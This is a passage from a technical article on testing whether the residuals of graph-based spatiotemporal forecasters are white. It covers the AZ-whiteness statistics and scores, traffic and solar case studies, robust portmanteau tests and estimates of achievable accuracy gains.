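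The sign of C0 does not identify the cause. A negative value means that residuals change sign too often. This can happen with a short window, as here, or with a model that follows a noisy last reading too closely. C0 can also miss a short window because temporal pairs are only one step apart, as with the earlier series that partly repeats after a day.

Another possible cause is a network that makes poor use of an adequate window. On GPVAR-G, a recurrent network that received all the series together had an average C0 of 261, while one that received only each series' own past had −3.0. The first network had a larger error despite having more information. Lengthening the window would be the wrong remedy for such a network.

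The third cause is shared parameters. Many neural forecasters apply the same parameters to every series, so they fit an average behaviour that may suit no individual series. A common remedy is to add embeddings, which are short lists of numbers, one list per series, that the network learns and uses as extra inputs. Message passing, by contrast, lets the network combine information from neighbouring series. Cini and colleagues tested four message-passing networks with and without embeddings on GPVAR-L:

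| Network | C0 without embeddings | C0 with embeddings | Error without | Error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN+IMP | 13.8 | 1.4 | 0.381 | 0.320 |
| RNN+AMP | 13.1 | 1.8 | 0.364 | 0.320 |
| GCRNN-IMP | 15.2 | 2.4 | 0.371 | 0.320 |
| GCRNN-AMP | 10.5 | 1.8 | 0.352 | 0.320 |

The first two networks process each series over time before combining neighbours, and the other two do both at every step. IMP and AMP are two kinds of message passing. In all four networks, embeddings removed most of the correlation and brought the error to within 0.4% of the optimum. On GPVAR-G, where all series have the same coefficients, embeddings barely changed the error. This suggests that the missing series-specific parameters were the cause.

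C0 can also miss such differences between series. Suppose each value in one series is half the previous value plus noise, each value in another is minus half the previous value plus noise, and the two series have equal variances. The best shared coefficient is zero, which leaves residuals with lag-1 correlations of 0.5 and −0.5. These cancel, so C0 averages zero however long the record is.

Real sensors also differ from one another. Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026) measured how much autocorrelation varies between series, relative to its overall strength, in *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*. Among six traffic data sets, only MetrLA exceeded 0.1 on this measure. In the benchmarks of Cini and colleagues, embeddings cut a plain recurrent network's error on MetrLA from 3.54 to 3.15, while message passing without embeddings cut it only to between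 3.22 and 3.35.

### What a spatial failure can mean

On GPVAR-G, the plain recurrent network failed the spatial test because it ignored neighbours. Its C1 averaged 53.5. Adding message passing brought C1 to between −0.3 and −0.1 and removed nearly all of the avoidable error.

A model can receive the neighbours' readings and still fail the spatial test because it uses them badly. The network that took in all the series at once had an average C1 of 95.6, higher than that of the network that saw none of the neighbours.

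Neighbouring sensors can also share an error that isn't caused by links between them. If a forecaster's inputs don't show that today is a public holiday, its forecasts will be wrong in the same direction at every sensor. The remedy is to add the holiday to the inputs or to let the model adjust to the morning's errors. Such an error usually lasts for many time steps, so it raises both C0 and C1.

Finally, shared shocks such as a sudden shower leave correlation that no point forecast can remove.

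Zambon and Alippi conclude that the traffic residuals contain further information "that a model can, in principle, learn". *Spatially-informed transformers* (2025) goes further and treats any remaining spatial structure as "a systematic failure to model the underlying physics". As evidence, it maps one-step errors. A standard transformer leaves visible clusters, while a version with a built-in preference for nearby places leaves a Moran's I close to zero. This shows that the standard model's clusters were avoidable in that data set, but not that all spatial correlation is avoidable.

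In traffic data, unlike in GPVAR, the noise may not be independent between series. On PemsBay, the three graph networks had nearly the same error and C1. We'd expect this if they had all reached a floor set by shared shocks, but also if they all had the same weakness.

Results since 2022 give some support to the first explanation. In the benchmarks of Cini and colleagues, adding message passing to a recurrent network with embeddings reduced the error only from 1.59 to 1.58 on PemsBay, and from 3.15 to between 3.06 and 3.10 on MetrLA. The gains would probably be larger if ordinary message passing could use most of the correlation behind C1. But these errors cover longer horizons than the one-step forecasts behind C1, and a better architecture might still use more of the correlation.

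### Checks that tell the causes apart

#### The neighbours' past

If neighbours contain unused information, their earlier residuals may help predict a series' next one. After an unforeseeable shower, they don't. Martin and colleagues define a partial spatial correlation that an analyst can adapt to residuals. For each series and lag:

1. Compute the weighted sum of the neighbours' residuals at that lag.
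2. Regress the current residual on the series' own residual at that lag, and keep what is left over.
3. Do the same for the neighbours' sum.
4. Correlate the two leftovers.

The regressions remove indirect links, much as the space-time partial autocorrelation function does. In the earlier example of two sensors linked only through same-time shocks, the correlation of 0.3 with the neighbour's previous residual falls to zero.

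Martin and colleagues applied the measure to the raw readings, not to residuals. On MetrLA, PemsBay and four other traffic data sets, the partial spatial correlation was relatively small but persisted over many lags, while each sensor's own past was far more informative. Neighbours' past readings therefore seem to add some information, though probably not enough to explain same-time correlations as strong as those in the raw data. The measure captures only linear relationships along the given graph, and it adjusts for only one of a sensor's own past readings at a time.

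#### The average residual

An analyst can look for an error that all the series share by averaging the residuals over the series at each step and running a Ljung-Box test on the averages. Averaging removes most of the local noise but keeps the shared error. Suppose a shared component makes up 10% of the variance of each residual and has a lag-1 correlation of 0.5, and the rest is independent noise. A single series then has a lag-1 correlation of 0.05, while the average over 207 series has a lag-1 correlation of 0.48.

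If the averages are correlated over time, part of the shared error was predictable; otherwise, the shared error looks more like a series of unpredictable shocks. An average over a whole city can miss an error confined to one district, so the analyst may want to repeat the test on groups of neighbours.

#### Real and random neighbours

A more direct check is to train the forecaster with and without neighbours and compare errors on new data. Any gain could come from information that all series share, so the comparison also needs a network with randomly chosen neighbours. Maru and colleagues trained such a set of models. The errors below are total absolute errors as a percentage of the total observed value, averaged over three runs, for MetrLA one hour ahead and for electricity demand in 52 US grid areas 12 hours ahead.

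| Neighbours available to the network | MetrLA | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.74 | 6.18 |
| Real network (nearby roads or grid ties) | 7.64 | 5.27 |
| Random, same number for each series | 7.81 | 5.31 |
| Five series with the most similar changes | 6.87 | 5.00 |

For electricity, random neighbours helped almost as much as real ones, so most of the gain did not depend on which areas have grid ties. It probably came from movements common to many areas, though the networks with neighbours also had extra components that could have helped.

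On MetrLA, including nearby roads reduced the error by only 0.10 percentage points, less than the typical variation between runs. When Maru and colleagues rewired all the links at random, the error was 7.56, slightly lower than with the real road graph. This suggests that neighbours on the road graph added little to forecasts an hour ahead.

The last row complicates this reading. To choose those neighbours, Maru and colleagues took each sensor's change from one step to the next, subtracted the average change over all sensors, and linked each sensor to the five whose remainders were most positively correlated with its own. The error on MetrLA was 11% lower than with no neighbours. So other sensors did contain usable information, but the road graph was a poor guide to which ones. C1 might therefore change considerably with another graph.

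The way a network uses its neighbours also matters. With the same grid ties, a version that added neighbours at the end, without a learned gate to control how much they counted, had an error of 9.21% on electricity, compared with 6.18% without neighbours. A failed attempt to use neighbours therefore doesn't prove that they carry no useful information.

None of these checks can prove that a shock was unforeseeable, because that depends on what information the forecaster could have had. For example, adding a weather forecast as an input might make a sudden shower predictable. But if the neighbours' past residuals add no predictive information, the average residual is serially white, and several kinds of graph network fail to reduce the error, a high C1 is a weak reason to keep changing the point forecaster.

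### Reading and reporting the three statistics

In the table, "passes" means that a statistic lies within its thresholds, and "fails" means that it lies outside them.

| C0 | C1 | C½ | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | passes | No correlation detected along these links | Add links to longer lags and to neighbours' past |
| passes | passes | fails | Weak correlation of the same sign in both, or chance | Repeat on a longer record |
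| fails | passes | either | Short window, weak sequence model or missing series-specific parameters | Change one of these at a time and recompute C0 |
| passes | fails | either | Unused neighbours or shared shocks | Test neighbours' past residuals, then retrain with real and random neighbours |
| fails | fails, same sign | fails | Two separate problems, or one lasting error that neighbours share | Test the average residual for serial correlation |
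| fails | fails, opposite sign | either | Two correlations that partly or fully cancel | Disregard C½ and treat C0 and C1 separately |

An analyst should fix the graph and its weights before seeing the residuals, and report C0, C1 and C½ together, with their signs and the numbers of temporal and spatial links. A p-value alone is not enough, because the traffic results with p-values below 0.001 have statistics ranging from −6.5 to 1107.

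Running three tests also raises the rate of false positives. If the residuals are white and each test uses ±1.96, at least one of the three rejects about 11.5% of the time. Choosing the most extreme value over all λ would raise this to about 12%. A Bonferroni correction for three tests moves the thresholds to ±2.39 and lowers the overall rate to about 4%, slightly below 5% because C½ overlaps with the other two. An analyst who compares several forecasters should divide the 5% level by the total number of tests. Four forecasters require twelve tests, which gives thresholds of ±2.87.

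## Where and when is the leftover correlation?

C0 and C1 each summarise a whole table of residuals in one number. The same value can come from a few sensors, one bad week or slight correlation everywhere, and each needs a different repair. Zambon and Alippi therefore extended their test into AZ-analysis, which applies the same count of signs to parts of the table. They introduced it in *Where and How to Improve Graph-based Spatio-temporal Predictors* (2023), the first version of the follow-up paper they published in 2026.

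### From a test statistic to a score

The AZ-whiteness statistic is a poor guide to where correlation is strongest, because it grows with the number of links. Suppose that every weight is 1 and that 55% of links join residuals with the same sign, which count as +1, while 45% join residuals with opposite signs, which count as −1. With 100 links, the sum is 10 and the statistic is 10/√100 = 1. With 10,000 links, the sum is 1,000 and the statistic is 1,000/√10,000 = 10. The correlation is equally strong in both cases, but there is far more evidence of it in the second.

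The remedy is to divide the statistic by the largest value it could take. It reaches this maximum when every linked pair agrees in sign:

$$C_{\max}=\frac{\sum w_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum w_{ab}^2}} ,$$

which is √m for m links of equal weight. The ratio is the correlation score,

$$c=\frac{C}{C_{\max}}=\frac{\sum w_{ab}\,\operatorname{sgn}(e_a e_b)}{\sum w_{ab}} .$$

The score is the weighted average sign. With equal weights, it is the share of pairs that agree in sign minus the share that disagree, which is 0.1 in both cases above. For normal residuals, a score of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16.

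The traffic results in the previous section look different on this scale. If the PemsBay test set was the last fifth of the record, as in the split that Martin and colleagues use, it has about 3.4 million temporal pairs, and C0 could be at most about 1,840. FCRNN, the network that took in all the sensors as one long input, had a C0 of 1035.1. Its score would then be 0.56, which means that 78% of successive residuals had the same sign. Graph WaveNet's C0 of 7.1 is well beyond the threshold of 1.96, but its score would be only 0.004.

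Negative scores are harder to interpret because −1 is not always possible. If three sensors are all neighbours of one another, at least one of the three pairs must have residuals of the same sign, so their score cannot fall below −1/3. On a road graph with many such triangles, a mildly negative spatial score can reflect a strong correlation.

Analysts can compute the score from temporal pairs, spatial pairs or both. The joint score lacks the balance between time and space that λ = ½ gives the statistic. With seven spatial links of weight 1 for every temporal link, it is 0.73 times the spatial score plus 0.27 times the temporal score. Temporal and spatial correlations of opposite sign can also cancel in the joint score, as they can in C½, so separate maps of the two scores are easier to interpret.

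### Series, time steps and neighbourhoods

The analyst locates the correlation by computing the same average over only some of the links. The table below shows which links each score uses and how much its temporal version varies by chance for white residuals from 60 series over 400 steps.

| Score | Links it uses | Temporal links | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | all links of one series, at every step | 399 | 0.05 |
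| Time step | all links of one step, including those to the steps before and after | 120 | 0.09 |
| Local | links around one series at one step | 2 | 0.71 |

Series scores show where the correlation is, and time scores show when, but together they can miss the pattern. Suppose the first 30 series have correlated residuals only in the first half of the record, and the other 30 only in the second half. Every series then has about the same score, and so does every time step. Only local scores, or series scores computed separately for each half, would reveal the two blocks.

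A spatial link counts towards the scores of both series it joins, so if two neighbouring sensors both have high spatial scores, the scores do not show which has the worse forecasts.

### A check with planted correlation

Zambon and Alippi tested the scores on the artificial residuals described earlier, with 60 series and 400 time steps. They had added spatial and temporal correlation to parts of the table, and the scores for individual series and time steps identified those parts.

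All three tests clearly rejected whiteness, but the correlation over the whole table was modest. There are 60 × 399 = 23,940 temporal pairs, so C0 could be at most 155. Its value was 16.2, which gives a score of 0.105 and means that about 55% of successive residuals agreed in sign. Strong correlation in part of the table is possible even when the average is this low. If all the temporal correlation lay in a quarter of the table, for example, the score there would be about 0.42, which for normal residuals means a correlation of 0.61.

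When about 20% of the readings were missing, C0 fell to 14.7, but its maximum also fell, to about 138, so the score was 0.106. The missing data reduced the evidence for the correlation but hardly changed its estimated size. Another version of the check used residuals from a mixture of distributions, which the test allows as long as each has a median of zero.

Zambon and Alippi also compared the scores with autocorrelation, which resembles the temporal score of a series, and Moran's I, which resembles the spatial score of a time step. Both use the values of the residuals, so a single noisy series can dominate Moran's I. If 59 sensors have an error variance of 1 and one has a variance of 100, the sum of squares in the denominator averages 159, compared with 60 if all had a variance of 1. Correlation among the 59 quiet sensors then contributes about 38% as much to Moran's I. The AZ scores count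 every pair's sign in the same way, however noisy the sensor.

Because the score ignores the size of errors, two errors of 0.1 km/h count as much as two errors of 20 km/h, and a high score can come from errors too small to notice. Both of Zambon and Alippi's case studies on real data show high scores without high errors.

### Filled gaps in the traffic data

In the Los Angeles traffic data, MetrLA, Zambon and Alippi found high scores where missing readings had been replaced by the last observed value. The forecast error did not rise at the same places and times. *Graph Convolutional Networks for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Values* (2022) reports that 8.11% of MetrLA readings are missing, compared with 0.0031% in PemsBay.

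Suppose, for example, that a sensor fails just after recording 60 km/h, and the data set repeats 60 for the next hour, or 12 steps. If the model forecasts a slight slowdown to 58.5 km/h each time, the residual is 1.5 km/h at all 12 steps. All 11 temporal pairs within the gap agree in sign, so their score is 1, the maximum. Yet this error is smaller than the graph networks' average errors on these data, which were about 2.1 km/h. If neighbouring sensors fail together, their residuals may also have the same sign, which raises the spatial score.

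Changing the forecaster to remove this correlation would only make it better at predicting artificial readings. The analyst should instead leave the filled values out of the test. The version in Torch Spatiotemporal accepts a mask that marks which residuals to use. Masking does not change the model's inputs, so forecasts made just after a gap may still depend on old readings. *Graph-based Forecasting with Missing Data through Spatiotemporal Downsampling* (2024) also fills gaps with the last observed value for networks that cannot handle missing inputs, but it gives them the mask as an extra input so they can learn to treat filled values differently. It averages the error over valid observations only.

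In another test, Zambon and Alippi injected correlation into five series. It showed in the scores but not in the error. This is possible because an average error depends only on the size of each residual, while correlation depends on how residuals are arranged. For instance, take independent normal residuals with variance 1 and replace them with

$$e_t=0.5\,e_{t-1}+\sqrt{0.75}\,z_t ,$$

where $z_t$ is fresh normal noise with variance 1. The variance is still 1, so the mean squared error and the mean absolute error are the same as before. But the lag-1 correlation is now 0.5, and the temporal score averages 1/3. Over 400 steps, that is more than six times the standard deviation for white residuals. A one-step forecaster that added half of its last residual to the next forecast would cut the error variance by 25%.

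### Solar forecasts at dawn and dusk

Zambon and Alippi also examined forecasts of solar irradiance, the power of sunlight per unit area, at 487 places in England. The residuals were correlated around dawn and dusk, when the absolute error was low, so an analyst looking for the largest errors would have focused on other hours.

Errors are low when the sun is near the horizon because there is little sunlight to forecast. The correlation could come from a shared error in timing. The sun rises at similar times in neighbouring places, so if a model predicts that the morning will brighten slightly too early, its forecasts will be too high in all of them. Forecasts that were 3 watts per square metre too high everywhere would have a small error but a spatial score of 1.

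If this happens every morning, the model is biased at that hour, and its past errors could be used to correct the bias. Subtracting one median per series would not remove it, because errors at other hours may have the opposite sign. A better check is to subtract a separate median for each hour of the day, preferably within each month because the time of sunrise changes through the year. If the high scores disappear, a bias that depends on the hour and the time of year probably caused them.

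The forecasts were also made several hours ahead. At such horizons, even the best forecaster's successive errors can be correlated, though this alone does not explain why the correlation was concentrated at dawn and dusk.

This correlation would not have shown up in many solar studies because they exclude these hours. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (2022) says validation is usually limited to times when the sun is more than 5 to 10 degrees above the horizon, partly because measurements near sunrise and sunset are poor. But it warns that forecasts for the first and last hours of daylight can be very important for managing energy systems. *FarSky* (2026), which forecasts irradiance from sky images, likewise keeps only samples with the sun above 10 degrees, because the images are worse and the measurements less certain when the sun is lower.

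Faulty sensors probably don't explain the English results, because the data come from a weather model. The way a forecaster represents sunlight could explain them. Some forecasters use the clear-sky index, the ratio of actual irradiance to the irradiance expected without clouds. *On the Importance of Clearsky Model in Short-Term Solar Radiation Forecasting* (2025) notes that this index is prone to large errors at dawn and dusk. If the expected irradiance is 10 watts per square metre, getting it wrong by 5 changes the ratio drastically, while at midday the same error would hardly matter. Low sun can also cause trouble for forecasters that don't use the index.

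Night-time values would make the scores still harder to interpret. Irradiance is zero at night, so a network that always forecasts 0.1 then has a negative residual at every place and hour. Every pair of residuals therefore has the same sign, and the score is 1 even though the forecasts are almost perfect. An analyst should leave those hours out.

### How small a region can a score describe?

A score for a small region is noisy because it averages few links. For example, if the residuals are white and one of them has two temporal links and four spatial ones, all of equal weight, then all six pairs agree in sign with probability 1/64. In a table of 60 series and 400 steps, about 375 residuals would have the maximum local score by chance.

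Including more links reduces the noise but makes the location less precise. For sensors in a line, a block of five sensors and nine steps contains 40 temporal and 36 spatial links, and its score has a standard deviation of 0.11 under chance alone. Suppose that only two adjacent sensors are affected, for four steps, and that all their residuals in those steps have the same sign. This region contains 10 of the 76 links, so the block's score averages 0.13. This is too close to the chance variation to stand out, even though the correlation within the region is perfect.

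Searching many regions also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, about three of 60 white series and 20 of 400 white time steps would have significant scores. A Bonferroni correction for 60 series raises the threshold for a temporal series score from about 0.10 to 0.17. Another option is to use the first part of the test period to find suspicious sensors or hours, and the second part to test only those.

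Even a score that persists on new data does not identify the cause. One possible cause is a sensor that behaves differently from the others. Martin and colleagues simulated 50 linked series over 500 steps and found that eleven graph networks recovered less of the predictable signal as the series differed more in how strongly each depended on its own past. Giving one of these networks, T-GCN, separate normalisation parameters for each series made it the best of the group. A sensor with a high temporal score might therefore need its own parameters. But a biased forecast or a filled gap in the data can produce the same score, and checking for these first takes less work than retraining the network.

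## When is a rejection a false alarm, or too small to matter?

A test can reject whiteness because one of its assumptions fails, even though past residuals would not improve the forecast. It can also detect a real correlation that is too small to be worth using. Before changing the forecaster, an analyst should check whether the variance of the residuals changes, whether the residuals come from the training data, and whether every series has a median of zero. The analyst can then estimate how much using the remaining correlation could improve accuracy.

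### Changing variance

The Ljung-Box test assumes that in white noise each residual autocorrelation $r_h$ has a variance of about 1/n, where n is the number of time steps. If past residuals say nothing about the average of the next one but its variance changes, the variance of $r_h$ is closer to

$$\frac1n\cdot\frac{\operatorname{average}(e_t^2\,e_{t-h}^2)}{\left[\operatorname{average}(e_t^2)\right]^2}.$$

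The second fraction is 1 if a large residual is no more likely than usual h steps after another. If large residuals cluster in time, their products are large and the fraction exceeds 1.

Suppose a sensor's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 3 km/h during six busy hours each day and 1 km/h otherwise. The average squared error is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3. For successive five-minute readings, the average product of two squared errors is about 0.25 × 81 + 0.75 × 1 = 21, so the fraction is 21/3² = 2.33. A 5% test of lag 1 then rejects about 20% of the time, and a Ljung-Box test of lags 1 to 5 about 45% of the time. At a lag of 12 hours, each busy-hour error is paired with a quiet-hour one, so the fraction falls to 0.56 and the test rejects less than 1% of the time.

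Hosking's test has the same weakness because it standardises the residuals with one covariance matrix for the whole record. If two such sensors have independent errors and the same busy hours, all four correlations at lag 1 vary more than the test assumes, and it rejects about 40% of the time.

Volatility can also depend on past values rather than on the time. In the first section's example, the product of three successive normal draws, the fraction at lag 1 is 9. In a long record, a 5% test of that lag would therefore reject about half the time, even though no forecast of the next value beats zero.

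Boubacar Maïnassara and Saussereau (2024), in *Diagnostic checking in multivariate ARMA models with dependent errors*, measured the effect in 1,000 simulated series per setting. They fitted the correct model each time, with one past value and one past error. One kind of noise came from a GARCH model, in which the variance of the next shock depends on the size of recent shocks. With 2,000 time steps, the rejection rates at a nominal 5% were

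| Noise | Lags tested | Ljung-Box | Their robust test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 13.8% | 4.0% |
| Independent | 12 | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| GARCH | 3 | 26.8% | 4.4% |
| GARCH | 12 | 19.9% | 7.3% |
| Product of two successive draws | 3 | 21.3% | 5.5% |
| Product of two successive draws | 12 | 8.8% | 4.4% |

The 13.8% in the first row comes from fitting the model, and testing more lags almost removes it. Testing more lags also helps with the product of two draws, where only the lag-1 correlation varies too much. It helps much less with GARCH noise, whose volatility lasts for many steps. A longer record didn't help with GARCH noise. With 10,000 steps and 12 lags, the Ljung-Box test still rejected the correct model 22.5% of the time.

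The distortion can be much milder. Chang, Yao and Zhou simulated 300 steps of noise in which each underlying shock had its own weak volatility clustering. With three series, Hosking's test rejected between 3.0% and 7.0% of the time and the Li-McLeod test between 4.2% and 9.4%. With 150 series, both tests almost never rejected, because the bias from having too many series for the record length outweighed the effect of volatility clustering.

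### Tests that allow for changing variance

Taylor proposed a simple correction in 1984. It replaces the assumed variance with one estimated from the products themselves:

$$\tilde t_h=\frac{\sum_t e_t\,e_{t-h}}{\sqrt{\sum_t e_t^2\,e_{t-h}^2}} .$$

In the example with busy hours, the lag-1 denominator is about 1.53 times as large as the ordinary test implies, so an apparently significant value of 2.5 becomes 1.64, which is within ±1.96.

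Summing the squares of these values over several lags is not always enough, because the products $e_te_{t-1}$ and $e_te_{t-2}$ share a residual and can be correlated when the noise is dependent. In *Robust Tests for White Noise and Cross-Correlation*, Dalla, Giraitis and Phillips (2020) therefore estimate the correlations between the products at different lags, set those not significant at the 1% level to zero, and use the resulting matrix to standardise the sum. The threshold again comes from a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per lag. Their theory covers martingale differences whose variance also changes over the record. They provide a similar test for lagged cross-correlation between two series.

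The correction can change the conclusion on real data. Dalla and colleagues examined daily returns on the FTSE 100 share index from 2008 to 2018. Under the ordinary thresholds, the correlations at lags 2 and 5 were significant at the 1% level and those at lags 3 and 4 at the 5% level. Under the robust thresholds, the correlation was not significant at any lag, even at the 5% level.

Other methods make different assumptions about the noise. *Testing for Autocorrelation Using a Modified Box-Pierce Q Test* (Lobato, Nankervis and Savin, 2001) modified the Box-Pierce statistic for series that are uncorrelated but dependent. The test in their follow-up, *Testing for Zero Autocorrelation in the Presence of Statistical Dependence* (2002), estimates the whole covariance matrix of the autocorrelations. This test remains valid for some noise that is uncorrelated but predictable, which the theory of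 Dalla and colleagues excludes. But it assumes that the variance does not change on a schedule, so the test of Dalla and colleagues suits traffic errors better.

Francq and Raïssi (2007) kept the usual portmanteau statistic for vector autoregressions and changed its threshold. When the errors are dependent, the statistic follows a weighted sum of chi-square variables, with weights they estimate from the data. *Corrected portmanteau tests for VAR models with time-varying variance* (2011) deals with errors whose variance changes over time.

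The robust test in the table above divides by a measure of how much the running totals of the products fluctuate, which avoids estimating a covariance matrix. Its theory also accounts for the fitted parameters. You can also simulate the threshold from blocks of the observed series, which preserve much of the dependence within them. Horowitz, Lobato and colleagues (2005), in *Bootstrapping the Box-Pierce Q test*, found that this essentially removed the excess rejections with 500 time steps.

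Robust tests generally need more data. To compare power fairly, Boubacar Maïnassara and Saussereau adjusted the thresholds so that every test had the same false-positive rate. They generated series with independent noise and fitted a model that used one past value too few. When the tests used 12 lags and the series had 500 steps, their test detected the error 42% of the time and the Ljung-Box test 71%. With 2,000 steps, the rates were 95% and 100%. Testing several series together requires even more data. With two series and 500 steps, their test had an acceptable false-positive rate under most kinds of dependent noise only when it used a single lag. *Diagnostic checking of periodic vector autoregressive time series models with dependent errors* recommends its own corrected test only for series of about 1,000 steps or more.

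*Portmanteau autocorrelation tests under Q-dependence and heteroskedasticity* also warns that the loss of power may be substantial. Its test can skip the first q lags, which suits forecasts several steps ahead because their errors overlap.

The AZ-whiteness test needs no such correction, because it uses only signs.

### Training residuals and new data

As the section on portmanteau tests showed, fitting a model removes some correlation from its own training residuals. On new data, estimation error has the opposite effect. Take the autoregression $y_t=\varphi y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, and suppose the analyst's estimate of φ is too high by δ. The residual on new data is

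$$e_t=\varepsilon_t-\delta\,y_{t-1}.$$

Since $y_{t-1}$ contains the previous shock $\varepsilon_{t-1}$, successive residuals have a correlation of about −δ. With n training steps, δ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{(1-\varphi^2)/n}$. For φ = 0.5, a 5% test of lag 1 with the usual threshold of $1.96$ divided by the square root of the number of residuals then rejects at these rates:

| Residuals tested | Rejection rate |
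|---|---|
| Training data | 0.01% |
| New data, a quarter as long as the training data | 7% |
| New data, as long as the training data | 14% |
| New data, ten times as long | 50% |

The rejections on new data are not strictly false alarms, because the estimated coefficient is slightly wrong. But on average this raises the mean squared error by only a fraction 1/n, where n is the number of training steps, or 0.1% after 1,000 steps. Correcting the coefficient would take more training data rather than a different kind of model.

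Conditions can also change after training. Suppose a sensor's forecasts are unbiased for the first half of a 2,000-step test period and 2 km/h too high for the second half, perhaps because of roadworks. The rest of the error is independent noise with a variance of 16. The residuals then average 1 km/h above their overall mean in the first half and 1 km/h below it in the second, which gives them a correlation of about 1/17, or 0.06, at every short lag. Over ten lags, this raises the average Ljung-Box statistic from 10, its value for white noise, to about 79, well above the threshold of 18.3.

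Dalla and colleagues found that both the ordinary tests and their own robust tests rejected uncorrelated series when the mean changed partway through. They also found that two independent series appeared cross-correlated when their means shifted at the same time, so they recommend checking that the mean is constant before testing for correlation. If the residuals' mean isn't constant, the forecaster has a real fault, but re-estimating its average level on recent data may be enough to fix it.

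### What this means for neural networks

The usual correction subtracts the number of fitted parameters from the test's degrees of freedom, which makes no sense for a neural network. Testing a network with 100,000 parameters over 20 lags would leave −99,980 degrees of freedom. The subtraction works in a linear model because least squares forces certain combinations of residuals and inputs to be exactly or nearly zero. Network training usually stops when the error on separate validation data stops falling, so these constraints need not hold. The number of parameters therefore doesn't measure how much correlation training has removed.

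Chang, Yao and Zhou's theorem on fitted models covers nonlinear models in principle, but neural networks don't meet its condition that the estimated parameters converge to one true set of values. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the forecasts, so there is no single true set. An analyst would instead have to show that the forecasts themselves approach the best ones quickly enough.

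Testing on new data removes the need to correct for the number of fitted parameters. If the trained network gives the best possible one-step forecasts, its residuals on new data are the innovations, however many parameters it has. If its forecasts are slightly off, a test on a long enough record will usually detect some correlation and reject whiteness. That rejection applies to the network as trained and does not show that its architecture is inadequate.

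Estimation error does not always cause a rejection, even in a fairly long record. In 2022, Zambon and Alippi trained Graph WaveNet on 70% of an artificial record of 30 series over 30,000 steps and kept 20% for testing. The model's mean absolute error was 0.324, against an optimum of 0.319, and its temporal, spatial and joint statistics were all between 0.1 and 0.3, too small to reject whiteness.

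### A bias in each series

As an earlier section showed, independent residuals that are positive 60% of the time have an average sign product of 0.04 instead of zero. Over a million temporal pairs, C0 therefore averages 0.04 × 1,000 = 40, far beyond the threshold of 1.96.

Subtracting the overall median does not fix this if the bias differs between series. Suppose half of the sensors have positive residuals 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. Over all sensors, half of the residuals are positive, so the overall median is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. But successive residuals at each sensor have the same sign 52% of the time, and C0 still averages 40.

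Let $p_i$ be the probability of a positive residual at sensor i, and let $q_i=2p_i-1$. For independent residuals, the average sign product is $q_i^2$ for temporal pairs at sensor i and $q_iq_j$ for spatial pairs of sensors i and j. Biases in opposite directions can therefore cancel in C1, where the result depends on which sensors are neighbours, but not in C0.

In 2022, a test by Zambon and Alippi found a non-zero median residual for all twelve trained forecasters, with p-values of 0.01 or less, though they wrote in 2026 that residuals are centred at zero in most practical settings. The medians were small, at most 0.032 in absolute value, and subtracting them barely changed the AZ-whiteness statistics. A bias common to all sensors therefore doesn't explain those statistics, but separate biases that average out across sensors still could.

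Biases at individual sensors could easily explain the smallest statistics. On PemsBay, Graph WaveNet had a C0 of 7.1, which independent residuals would also give if each sensor's forecasts were too low 53% of the time or too high 53% of the time. FCRNN's C0 of 1035.1 would require about 87%, so bias is a much less likely explanation there.

Subtracting each series' median fixes this, ideally with the median estimated on separate data such as the validation set. Estimating it on the test data makes half of each series' residuals positive, so successive signs disagree slightly more often than they would by chance. For N independent series of T steps, this shifts C0 by about $-\sqrt{N/(T-1)}$. With 325 sensors, the shift is −0.18 over 10,426 steps and −1.8 over 100 steps.

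Whether the bias matters depends on its cause. If the residuals are normal and positive 60% of the time, their mean is 0.25 standard deviations above zero, and adding a constant to the forecast would cut the mean squared error by 6%. If they are skewed with a mean of zero, 60% can still be positive, but adding a constant would not reduce the mean squared error.

### From a statistic to a gain in accuracy

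Zambon and Alippi note that their analysis does not measure how much a model could improve. For temporal pairs, the correlation score c gives a rough estimate. It is C0 divided by its largest possible value, which is 1,841 for a test set made up of a fifth of PemsBay's 52,128 steps. If the residuals are normal and all sensors have the same lag-1 correlation, that correlation is

$$\rho=\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi c}{2}\right).$$

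The best linear correction based on a sensor's last residual adds ρ times that residual to the next forecast, and cuts the mean squared error by a fraction ρ². For the 2022 traffic results, assuming that the statistics come from the test sets and ignoring gaps in the data, this gives

| Data and model | C0 | Score | Implied correlation | Largest gain in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PemsBay, FCRNN | 1035.1 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 60% |
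| PemsBay, GatedGN | 25.2 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.05% |
| PemsBay, Graph WaveNet | 7.1 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004% |
| MetrLA, FCRNN | 238.5 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 10% |
| MetrLA, Graph WaveNet | −6.5 | −0.005 | −0.009 | 0.007% |

All five statistics are beyond ±1.96, but only the two for FCRNN suggest a correction worth making. Even with that correction, FCRNN would be much less accurate than the graph networks on PemsBay. Its mean absolute error would fall from 2.02 to about 1.28 if the error distribution kept the same shape, while the graph networks already had errors of about 0.84.

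Uncertainty about C0 hardly affects the conclusion for Graph WaveNet. In an earlier illustration, correlation between sensors at the same step could raise the standard deviation of C0 to 3.7. The 95% interval for the score would then be about 0 to 0.008. Even at the upper end, the correlation would be 0.012 and the gain 0.015%.

An analyst can decide in advance what gain would justify a change. A gain of 1% requires a correlation of 0.1, which corresponds to a score of 0.064 and, on PemsBay, a C0 of 117. A C0 at the significance threshold of 1.96 corresponds there to a gain of only 0.0003%. In short records, the test can instead miss a gain large enough to matter. For one sensor over 100 steps, a score of 0.15 implies a gain of 5%, but its C0 of 1.5 isn't significant.

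These estimates apply to one correction shared by all sensors. If half the sensors had a correlation of 0.2 and the other half −0.2, the overall score would be zero, but a separate correction for each sensor would cut the mean squared error by 4%. It is therefore safer to compute the score for each sensor, convert it to a correlation, and average the squares. With about 10,400 steps per sensor, chance alone would add only about 0.02% to that average.

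The estimates also leave out longer lags and neighbours' past residuals, which could add to the gain. The same conversion doesn't work for C1, which compares residuals from the same step.

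## Does using the leftover correlation improve forecasts?

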